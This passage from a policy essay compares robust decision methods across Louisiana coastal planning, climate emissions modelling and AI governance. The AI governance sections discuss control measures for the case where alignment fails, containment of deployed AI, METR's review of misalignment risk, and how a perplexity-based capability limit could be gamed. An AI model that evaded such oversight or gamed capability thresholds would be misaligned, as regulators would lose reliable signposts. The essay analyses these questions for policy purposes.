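The Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion became a central project in the plan. It would have let muddy river water flow through the levee into the Barataria Basin, south of New Orleans, and built nearly 20 square miles of land over 50 years. The money came from the settlement for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Shrimpers and oyster growers objected that so much fresh water would ruin their fishing grounds.

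On April 4, 2025, Governor Jeff Landry paused Louisiana's Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion for 90 days. He wrote that its cost had passed $3 billion and threatened other restoration work, according to Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Cancels Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion*. The Army Corps of Engineers suspended the federal permit, and in July the state ended the project. The Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority blamed costs, permit problems and lawsuits in *State, Louisiana Trustee Implementation Group Announce Termination of Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Funding* (2025). WWNO (2025), a New Orleans radio station, named political fights over the cost and the harm to industries such as oyster harvesting as key causes. By then, the project had received $618.52 million of its $2.26 billion budget, according to Baird Maritime's *Louisiana terminates $2.26b sediment diversion project*.

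The fishers' losses had been forecast. According to the Waterways Journal, the Corps's suspension letter listed greatly reduced numbers of brown shrimp and oysters, more flooding in nearby communities, cultural and economic losses, and the "functional extinction" of some local dolphins. The 2012 planners had also calculated effects on shrimp and oyster habitat and scored projects on their support for traditional fishing communities. But they ranked projects by their effects on land and flood damage. The fishing measures were secondary. Planners could use them to compare or adjust packages of projects, but no project had to meet a separate acceptability threshold for the fishers.

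A separate search for futures in which the diversion fails fishers might have changed the discussion, though perhaps not the result. The diversion sends fresh water and mud into a salty basin, so it would probably fail oyster growers in almost every future. Planners would then have known early that they had to shrink it, move it or persuade the growers to accept compensation. The state did budget more than $300 million to offset the harm to fisheries and communities, but many fishers still opposed the project, perhaps because money can replace a lost harvest more easily than a family's way of life.

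The conflict was also partly about timing, because the fishers would have lost income soon after the gates opened, while most of the new land would have formed over decades and benefited people who may now be children.

The fishers' opposition may not have been decisive in the cancellation. At $3 billion, the project would have cost about $150 million per square mile of land, and a sharp rise in cost can make a project rank poorly even if everyone has the same values. Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *Louisiana Cancels Landmark Restoration Project, Undermining Decades of Coastal Progress* (2025) blames the state authority's actions for both the permit suspension and the cancellation. The state now plans to build land with dredged mud and is considering a diversion about a quarter of the size, according to St. Mary Now's *State scraps Barataria project, citing cost*. The new plan might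 be a better compromise, or it might build too little land to matter.

### Testing emissions cuts in 100 models

A plan for cutting greenhouse gas emissions has to work for people who disagree about much more than how to manage a river basin. Rich and poor countries, hot and cold countries, and people living now and in 2200 have different interests. Iverson's study and the comparison by Hall and colleagues varied the assumptions of a single climate-economy model. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, varied the model's structure.

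They built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five formulas for the economic damage from warming. For each model they calculated the best path of emissions cuts up to 2300. They then tested each path in all 100 models and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret, with regret measured in total human welfare.

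The chosen path reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80 percent of the paths reach zero later than that, and 30 percent only after 2100. Under the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on the model. Across all the paths, it averages 2.6°C and can reach 5°C. Most of the paths cut emissions rapidly until 2030, so the models' results differ less for the next few years than for the rest of the century.

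Fast cuts do well because emitting too much causes larger regrets than emitting too little. When a path overshoots the best level of emissions by about 500 billion tons of carbon, its average regret is about four times as high as when it undershoots by the same amount, and its largest regret is about 15 times as high. Most of the difference comes from one damage formula, in which warming slows economic growth instead of just reducing each year's output. These losses accumulate, so if warming lowered annual growth from 2 to 1.8 percent, the economy after a century would be about 18 percent smaller than it would have been.

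Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path that maximizes average welfare when all 100 models count equally. It reaches zero emissions almost 30 years later. But the path with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, and they conclude that their result doesn't depend much on which form of regret they use.

That conclusion seems too strong. By their definition, a path's average regret is

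(average of the best possible welfare in each model) − (average welfare under this path)

The first term is the same for every path, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average welfare. The two answers differ because the researchers chose the low-regret path from their 100 candidates but ran a new search for the path with the highest average welfare. If that search worked properly and had the same limits, the slower path it found must have an average regret at least as low as the low-regret path's. The argument for reaching zero by 2050 therefore depends mainly on wanting to avoid the largest regrets. Many people would consider this sensible caution, but others may not share this attitude to risk.

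The results also depend on the choice of models. The study includes five damage formulas, but its two versions of the cost of cutting emissions differ mainly in when technology can start removing more carbon dioxide than people emit. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Adding a model in which rapid cuts caused an economic or political crisis would have increased the regret from cutting too fast. The study's emissions paths also can't change as people learn more.

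The study provides little evidence about conflicting values, because it uses one formula for welfare throughout. In the main analysis, well-being a century from now gets 61 percent of the weight of well-being today. Rennels and colleagues also tried a version that lowers this weight to 37 percent and gives less weight to gains by richer generations. The best paths generally became slower, but the main findings held. They did not test a lower discount rate, which would give later generations more weight.

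The welfare total also hides conflicts between countries. In the formula where warming affects growth, cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia gain so much that the researchers had to cap their benefits at five times their normal output. A path with low regret for the world could still have high regret for a country that expects to gain from warming or depends on selling oil, and separate scores for each country would show this.

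### A proposal to include more values

In *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* (2021), Workman, Darch and colleagues argue that RDM could bring such disagreements into the open. They focus on carbon dioxide removal, especially burning plants for energy and storing the resulting carbon dioxide underground. Standard models often rely heavily on this technology to limit warming at the lowest cost, even though nobody has built it at close to the necessary scale. People who use these models may therefore adopt a policy that needs huge areas of land without debating whether that land should instead grow food or shelter wildlife.

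Workman and colleagues propose that representatives of different groups choose the goals of an RDM analysis, such as limiting warming, protecting food supplies and treating countries fairly. The tests would include futures where carbon storage fails. The researchers expect participants to be more willing to accept the result.

The proposal addresses a weakness in standard climate models, but Workman and colleagues did not carry out an analysis. They concede that participation is difficult for a global problem and suggest using a group of representatives. They also expect policymakers to be the main participants in the early rounds, when the framing of the problem has the most influence. Groups that join later might find that the analysts have already left out the option they care about, as happened with mandatory Upper Basin cuts on the Colorado River.

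### Why local plans came first

Robust methods have shaped local adaptation more than global emissions policy, mainly because the people who pay for local adaptation also benefit from it. Londoners who pay for a higher flood wall are protected by it, but a country that cuts emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with the whole world. If cutting a ton of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, a country that would suffer 2 percent of that damage gains only $4. Its government may therefore refuse to make the cut even if it agrees that the cut is robustly good for the world.

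No global authority can overrule that refusal. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their progress and submit new pledges every five years, which closely resembles an adaptive plan. But each country decides what to pledge, and nobody can force it to do more when the world misses its targets.

Signposts are also harder to use in global climate policy. The Thames agency can link barrier closures to the height of particular walls. Global temperature responds to decades of accumulated emissions, so a government that waits for a dangerous temperature before acting will act too late. Experts also disagree more about how warming affects economic growth than about whether a given tide will overtop a given wall.

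### What the successful cases share

The successful plans had a model that the main parties trusted, measurable signposts, an authority able to act, and enough time to adjust. This table compares the cases in this section and adds the Colorado River. The ratings are judgments.

| Case | Trusted model | Measurable signposts | Authority able to act | Time to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Delta Programme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |
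| Thames Estuary | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Now in doubt |
| Louisiana | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado River | Yes | Yes | Mainly in the Lower Basin | Very little |
| Global emissions | Disputed | Yes, but slow | No | Shrinking |

The list fits the Colorado River and global emissions fairly well, since in both cases no one has enough authority and time is short. It doesn't explain Louisiana, which had detailed models, a funded agency, and a 50-year plan, but whose authority to act also allowed it to abandon a central project after spending more than $600 million.

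Louisiana had no settlement with the people who stood to lose. In Lima, the analysts found savings that few people had reason to oppose. The Dutch guaranteed a minimum level of safety to everyone behind the main defenses and left the IJsselmeer's water level unchanged. Arizona went to court over Colorado River cuts it hadn't accepted. A settlement with those who stand to lose seems to matter at least as much as the other four conditions, but half a dozen cases that differ in so many other ways can't establish that. Planning is also easier where these conditions hold, so older methods might have done well there too.

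A law like the Delta Act might have protected Louisiana's project from a change of governor, but it might also have tied the state to a project whose cost had risen sharply. Landry argued that the situation had changed since the planners chose the diversion, and such a change is a legitimate reason to leave a pathway. His claim would have been easier to judge if the state had agreed in advance on a maximum cost, a maximum loss of oysters, and what it would build instead if either limit was passed.

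## The search for robust AI policies so far

AI policymakers have no equivalent of the river and flood models that planners used in the Netherlands and on the Colorado River. No government or company appears to have published a full robust decision analysis of AI policy. Researchers have run smaller exercises, mostly in 2026. Some tested policies in several futures, some compared people with opposed beliefs about which future is coming, and some changed the values used to score the results. Changing the values matters because a policy can succeed in every future by one party's standard and still be unacceptable to a party with a different standard.

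### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has produced the longest list. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies for Europe and tests them in five scenarios: AI progress slows (Plateau), a few firms dominate (Big AI), the United States and China compete for military and economic advantage (Arms Race), governments negotiate limits after a serious incident or warning (Diplomacy), and AI systems automate their own research (Takeoff).

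CFG started with more than forty options. Each evaluator rated every option's urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, then gave an overall level of confidence and picked ten favorites. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious dangers in it under a particular scenario. The panel was probably small, since three evaluators were enough to flag an option.

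The six most urgent options include AI safety science, research on hardening models against misuse, and a unified European capital market. CFG rates the capital market as critical in the Big AI and Arms Race scenarios, less urgent in Plateau, and politically difficult in every scenario.

This exercise compared options across different futures but used only one set of values, because CFG judged every option by whether it would strengthen Europe's position. Another party might score the same options differently. One option is a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train advanced models. Someone who thinks the main danger is a race among too many developers might count this option as a failure in Takeoff. The scores also rest on the evaluators' judgment, not on simulations.

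CFG warns that the options depend on one another and that adopting only some of them could fail. If each of the twenty options had an independent 90 percent chance of adoption, the chance of getting all twenty would be 12 percent. A fuller test would therefore include futures in which Europe adopts half the package.

### Agreement despite opposed forecasts

In April 2025, two groups published widely read forecasts that contradicted each other. In "AI 2027", AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. In "AI as Normal Technology", AI spreads gradually, as electricity did. That November, members of both groups published a joint essay in *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology".

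Three of the people who wrote "AI 2027" gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", expected people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet they all supported research on alignment (training AI to act on human values and expectations), and controls that would work even if that research failed. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and a ban on letting current AI systems control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

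This is good evidence that the policies are robust to beliefs, because real people with opposed forecasts endorsed them. But part of the agreement may not last. The "AI 2027" team thinks it might eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems that have been rigorously shown to be safe. They also expect controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment essential at that stage. The joint essay takes no position on a pause and doesn't compare different views about whose lives count, so Ruth and Omar could both sign it and still want launch dates decades apart.

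In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sorted policies by how much they depend on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. By AGI they mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They consider technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI arrives soon, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs depends on AGI arriving late.

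Sarma and colleagues also discuss the common argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If AGI comes late, early investment in testing and expertise will still be useful. But rules that come too early can favor large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. They warn that the argument, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of precaution.

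They varied beliefs about timing but left value judgments to decision makers, noting that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecasts and still weigh security against innovation differently.

In a second RAND report, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for shared goals. They argue that humanity needs a way to live alongside AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to achieve this. Yuan (2026), in an introduction of the same title for Chinese readers, highlights their claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed." This shared value could support a treaty, but it could also support a race if each country thinks that losing would end its self-determination.

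Other RAND researchers recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents and attacks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes four futures with large benefits from AI and different amounts of damage. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while another gains the same amount but starts two years later and loses only 20. The second country catches up eight years after the first one starts. Resilience could therefore appeal both to people who mainly want national advantage and to people who mainly want safety. But Jackson sets aside how benefits and damage fall on different groups and generations, which is where the three standards differ. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly favor measures that would help avoid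 disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

### Changing the rule or the weights

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) used the principles of RDM to ask what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis. They covered concentrated power, loss of control over AI, and biological and cyber attacks using AI. For each of these four threats, their design called for eight scenarios, one for every combination of three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether someone intended the harm. This was meant to avoid a lopsided sample like the one behind an American list of emergency capabilities, which was skewed because twelve of the fifteen scenarios involved terrorism.

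The team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities in each scenario. They asked whether the government could use each capability in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, and what harm it might do to others. They then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. For a "no-regret" rule, they counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without serious side effects. For another, they counted only those in which it would stop the crisis.

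Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so a government might prepare for both before deciding how much risk to accept. But mobilizing institutions would stop the crisis in only 4 percent of scenarios. The ability to contain a deployed AI system would do so in 32 percent, the highest share of any option. A search for broadly useful preparations can therefore favor coordination and neglect drastic powers that would stop the crisis in more scenarios.

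Mengesha and colleagues don't put much weight on the ranking, since most of the capabilities had no raters and none had more than two. They varied futures and attitudes to risk, but not whose lives count.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, varied values more directly. (This is Julia Barnett, not the Barnett who argues against long delays.) They scored combinations of policies with the formula

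*F* = *αM* − *βC* + *γD*

where *M* is the reduction in harm, *C* is the cost and *D* is public support. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* express how much each matters. For political manipulation with AI, they had 31 possible measures, which can form more than two billion combinations, so they used an evolutionary search. With equal weights, it selected only a few popular and cheap measures. With more weight on reducing harm, it selected many more.

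A language model produced the harm scores by rewriting short stories about the future as if the policies were in force, then rating how bad the new stories were. The researchers had matched its ratings to those of ordinary people, so the scores reflect perceived harm. They studied only near-term harms from AI in the media, with three stories for each harm. The method could help a group find out which measures depend on its weights, but it provides little evidence about how well any measure would work.

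### Simulating AI policy

Supporters of robust methods have sketched a fuller analysis in online forums. They would simulate developers, regulators and members of the public who respond to one another. The simulation might vary uncertain factors such as the speed of AI progress and the number of secret projects, along with policies such as licenses, audits and tracking of AI chips. A computer would search for good combinations of policies and test them in tens of thousands of futures. In 2026, someone who proposed building such software had found no computational exploratory modeling in AI governance. The same person warned that organizations sharing one model might all make the same mistake.

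*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closer. It models a company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer, and serving customers. In the main case, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the company reaches its most advanced system in 18 months. A regulator who wants more safety research can take computing power from customers or from capability research, but taking it from capability research delays that system.

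Gan ran the model with two forecasts of the chance that full-speed development ends in catastrophe, 75 percent and 25 percent. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during those months, and safety research gets most of the extra computing power early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent or from 25 to 14 percent. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. The condition that determines which source of computing power requires the smaller sacrifice was the same under both forecasts, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on where the computing power should come from.

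Gan also looked for a fixed division of computing power that a regulator could choose before knowing how well safety research works, using the rule that minimizes the largest regret. Committing in advance did little harm unless safety research also made AI more capable. He varied beliefs and technical assumptions but kept the single goal of minimizing the chance of catastrophe within limits on delay and lost services.

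### Five candidates under the three standards

These exercises and current policy debates suggest five candidates for a robust AI policy. The table shows how each one rates by the standards of Ruth, Omar and the elderly leader from the worked test. The ratings are judgments, not results from a model.

| Candidate | Leader (personal) | Ruth (humanity) | Omar (impartial) | Choice left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
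| Safety research | Accepts if it causes no delay | Accepts | Accepts | How much delay to allow for it |
| Outside testing and transparency | Accepts if it is quick | Accepts | Accepts | Which result stops a launch |
| Incident reporting | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | What happens after a report |
| Capacity to pause | Depends on who controls it | Probably accepts | Accepts | When to use it |
| Short pause once the capability exists | Accepts only a very short one | Accepts if the risk is substantial | Often finds it too short | How long to wait |

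The case for safety research is the strongest. If it lowers the risk without delaying the launch, it raises everyone's expected benefit from the launch by the same proportion. Under Gan's more pessimistic forecast, the chance of success rises from 25 to 49 percent, which nearly doubles the expected benefit for each of the three.

The agreement may end when safety research begins to cause delays. Gan calculates that slowing capability research requires the smaller sacrifice if that research uses more than about 64 percent of a company's computing power. According to its 2026 accounts, one leading company devoted at least 73 percent of its spending on computing to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the regulator should slow capability research, and the leading company might object.

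Outside testing also holds up under conflicting values. In the worked example, one test before launch satisfied all three parties at a threshold that no fixed launch date could meet. This worked because the developer had promised to act on the result. If a developer publishes its test results and launches regardless, testing is acceptable to everyone mainly because it has no effect.

Incident reporting passes because it is cheap and doesn't slow development much. It helps developers learn from accidents small enough to survive, but it can't help if the first serious accident kills everyone. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a more demanding version. AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file plans that, like an adaptive policy, state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies, and they could forfeit a bond if they failed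 to act. Companies would probably resist this more than simple reporting because it would limit their freedom in a crisis.

The capacity to pause includes legal authority, records of where AI chips are, and ways to check what data centers are doing. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", for joint limits by the United States and China. The project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and the monitoring technology might take one or two years to develop. Ruth and Omar both have reason to want this capacity, because it keeps the option of a pause open. But the leader may worry that a successor will use it against his wishes. Someone who fears a pause that never ends, one of the dangers on Bostrom's list, could refuse the capacity for the same reason.

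A short pause after the capability exists is the only candidate that settles part of the hard question. In the worked test, a delay of just under two years suited all three parties fairly well when the risk was moderate and safety work made steady progress. But with an 80 percent risk and slow progress, a one-year pause would raise Omar's chance of a good future only from 20 to about 22 percent, so he would have little reason to call it acceptable.

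The pause in Plan A is much longer. The two countries would stop raising the limit in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and spend about ten years using those systems to solve alignment and other problems, including disease. This could narrow the gap between the standards, because people would receive some of AI's benefits while they waited. If safety work removed 10 percent of the risk each year, people now alive should launch, under Bostrom's formula, once the risk fell to 18.6 percent. Halving the death rate before the launch would lower that threshold to about 10 percent.

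Plan A describes one future in which the United States makes only good choices, so it isn't a robustness test. It does discuss how a slow approach could fail. The agreement might collapse, better chips might make hidden projects easier, or a country might develop a dangerous system with the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors missed. It estimates that the last danger would take more than a decade to develop. An analyst could test the plan further by varying that estimate, the share of hidden chips and how long the agreement lasts.

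### What companies and governments have promised

Recent commitments mostly cover the policies that everyone can accept. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

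The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries and ten companies promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, a technology news site, they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

Both agreements could still be useful, because auditors and incident alerts can supply information that a stricter policy would need later. But an elderly leader who wants speed and an impartialist who wants a thirty-year delay could support the agreements without changing their minds about the launch.

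On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a proposal that comes closer to the hard choice. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. This would be an adaptive policy with a capability measure as its signpost, but someone would still have to decide what counts as adequate.

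Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th of *N* words that actually appear, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. Lower numbers mean better predictions, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity a company's model could reach without further safeguards.

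Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company could use this to make a model much better at planning or hacking without improving its text predictions, so the model would stay within the limit.

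Rules based on the amount of computing power used in training have a similar weakness. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that applied only above that level would not have covered them.

Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but an imperfect measure may still be worth agreeing on. Mengesha cites experiments, based on climate negotiations, in which people stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the threshold for disaster was. A known limit gives companies something to coordinate on, even if its exact position is partly arbitrary.

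Several measures together would be harder to game than one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from banking rules and proposes thresholds that tighten when capabilities grow quickly. Companies would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold than a fixed one. Participants in a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) preferred to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating much of research and development, because they thought benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk.

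### No validated model

The Bureau of Reclamation could test reservoir rules against more than a century of river records. Nobody has a comparable record of superintelligent systems, or of how quickly safety work makes them less dangerous.

Researchers can validate some parts of an AI policy model. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a test for computer simulations of how people and organizations respond to policies. It uses 1,233 laws and other policy documents, along with 679 cases that people labeled with the parties affected, what those parties did, and whether they gained or lost. Simulators can learn from policies dated before 2024, then make predictions about later ones. A language model trained further on these records best predicted who would gain or lose, and simulated parties that negotiated with each other did no better. The paper also cites a review of 35 simulation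 studies with AI agents, 15 of which judged their results only by whether they seemed plausible.

Such a test could show whether a simulator predicts lobbying or lawsuits, but not whether a model's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is right, because there are no past cases to check it against.

The best reply is that an analyst can vary the uncertain relationships, as Rennels and colleagues did with 100 climate models, and see which conclusions still hold. Gan's result about who should pay for safety research held after a large change in the forecast danger. This reply justifies using models to find which assumptions a decision depends on. It gives much less support to a claim that a policy succeeds in 80 percent of futures, because that share depends on which futures were sampled.

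### Outcomes that nobody can undo

No later review can correct a launch that has killed everyone. Supporters of adaptive policies can reply that the methods still help with earlier choices, such as a company's safety budget, its auditors' access or the length of a pause, and that the parties can set a separate, stricter threshold for the launch itself. Keeping humanity's options open by waiting is sensible here, but it isn't neutral between the standards, because some people alive today will die during the wait. Ruth and the leader can reasonably ask an analyst to count those deaths as irreversible too.

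### Rivals who respond to the policy

Unlike a river in a dam-planning problem, an AI developer's rivals may react to its plans, for example by speeding up when it plans a pause. Le and colleagues describe such reactions after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Chip companies lobbied to change the thresholds, manufacturers and allied countries reorganized their supplies, and China responded with controls of its own. An analyst who held everyone else's behavior fixed would have missed much of the policy's effect.

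An analyst could instead treat rivals' responses as uncertain factors and test policies that depend on what rivals do. Plan A takes this approach, with inspections meant to work even if each country tries to cheat. Mengesha points out that a conditional policy can also weaken protection. Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another company passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. That may be reasonable for one company that doesn't want to fall behind, but if every company has the same rule, one careless developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards. The analyst therefore needs to test the companies' policies together.

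### Leaders who gain from speed

The people with the most power over AI may have personal reasons to hurry. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73, and either might want an early launch if he used only the personal standard, since AI might extend his life by centuries. The dam operators on the Colorado and the engineers in London did not expect that from their projects. Company leaders may also gain more from being first than they lose from a danger that everyone shares.

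There is no evidence that either president thinks about AI this way, and leaders also care about their families, countries and reputations. A policy can give impatient people something in return for waiting, such as more money for medical research with existing AI systems. Law can also take the decision away from one person, for example by requiring an independent regulator's approval. These measures help if the people in power agree to them before they face the launch decision, when refusing to be bound would be harder to justify.

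### Signposts that come late or mislead

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported on November 20, 2026 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and counts a system as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. At that doubling rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year, so a government that needs a year to prepare a response would have to start preparing when systems reach a tenth of the task length it fears.

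Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. If two working weeks is 80 hours, METR's trend would reach that level in about six months. The trend may change, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects, but AI systems could easily reach that level between yearly reviews.

Perplexity could change just as suddenly. METR calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At the faster rate, a limit that had seemed seven years away would be reached in about one.

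A signpost can also indicate safety for reasons that won't last. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behavior. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It didn't find the safeguards or alignment training convincing enough, and it wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. A developer that treated "low risk" as a passed test could keep building more capable models until the main reason for that result no longer held.

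Outsiders may not see the evidence either. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but rivals and the public are left to trust METR's judgment about a signpost they can't check.

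One remedy is to act on forecasts, as the Environment Agency did with London's upstream walls. Anthropic's policy allows this. On November 10, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Acting on forecasts also means more false alarms. Mengesha notes that these weaken trust and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed warnings let harm build up. Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic tripwires would work, since AI has passed many striking milestones without a dramatic change in policy. They prefer to use indicators to guide regular reassessment, which is more flexible but could leave the parties negotiating the hardest question during an emergency, as the Colorado rules do when Lake Powell falls too low.

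The parties could at least decide in advance what happens if the evidence is missing or unclear. Omar would want an inconclusive test to count as a failure, so that the developer keeps working, while the leader would want it to count as a pass. Ruth's answer would depend on how dangerous the system seemed before the test and how long a better test would take.
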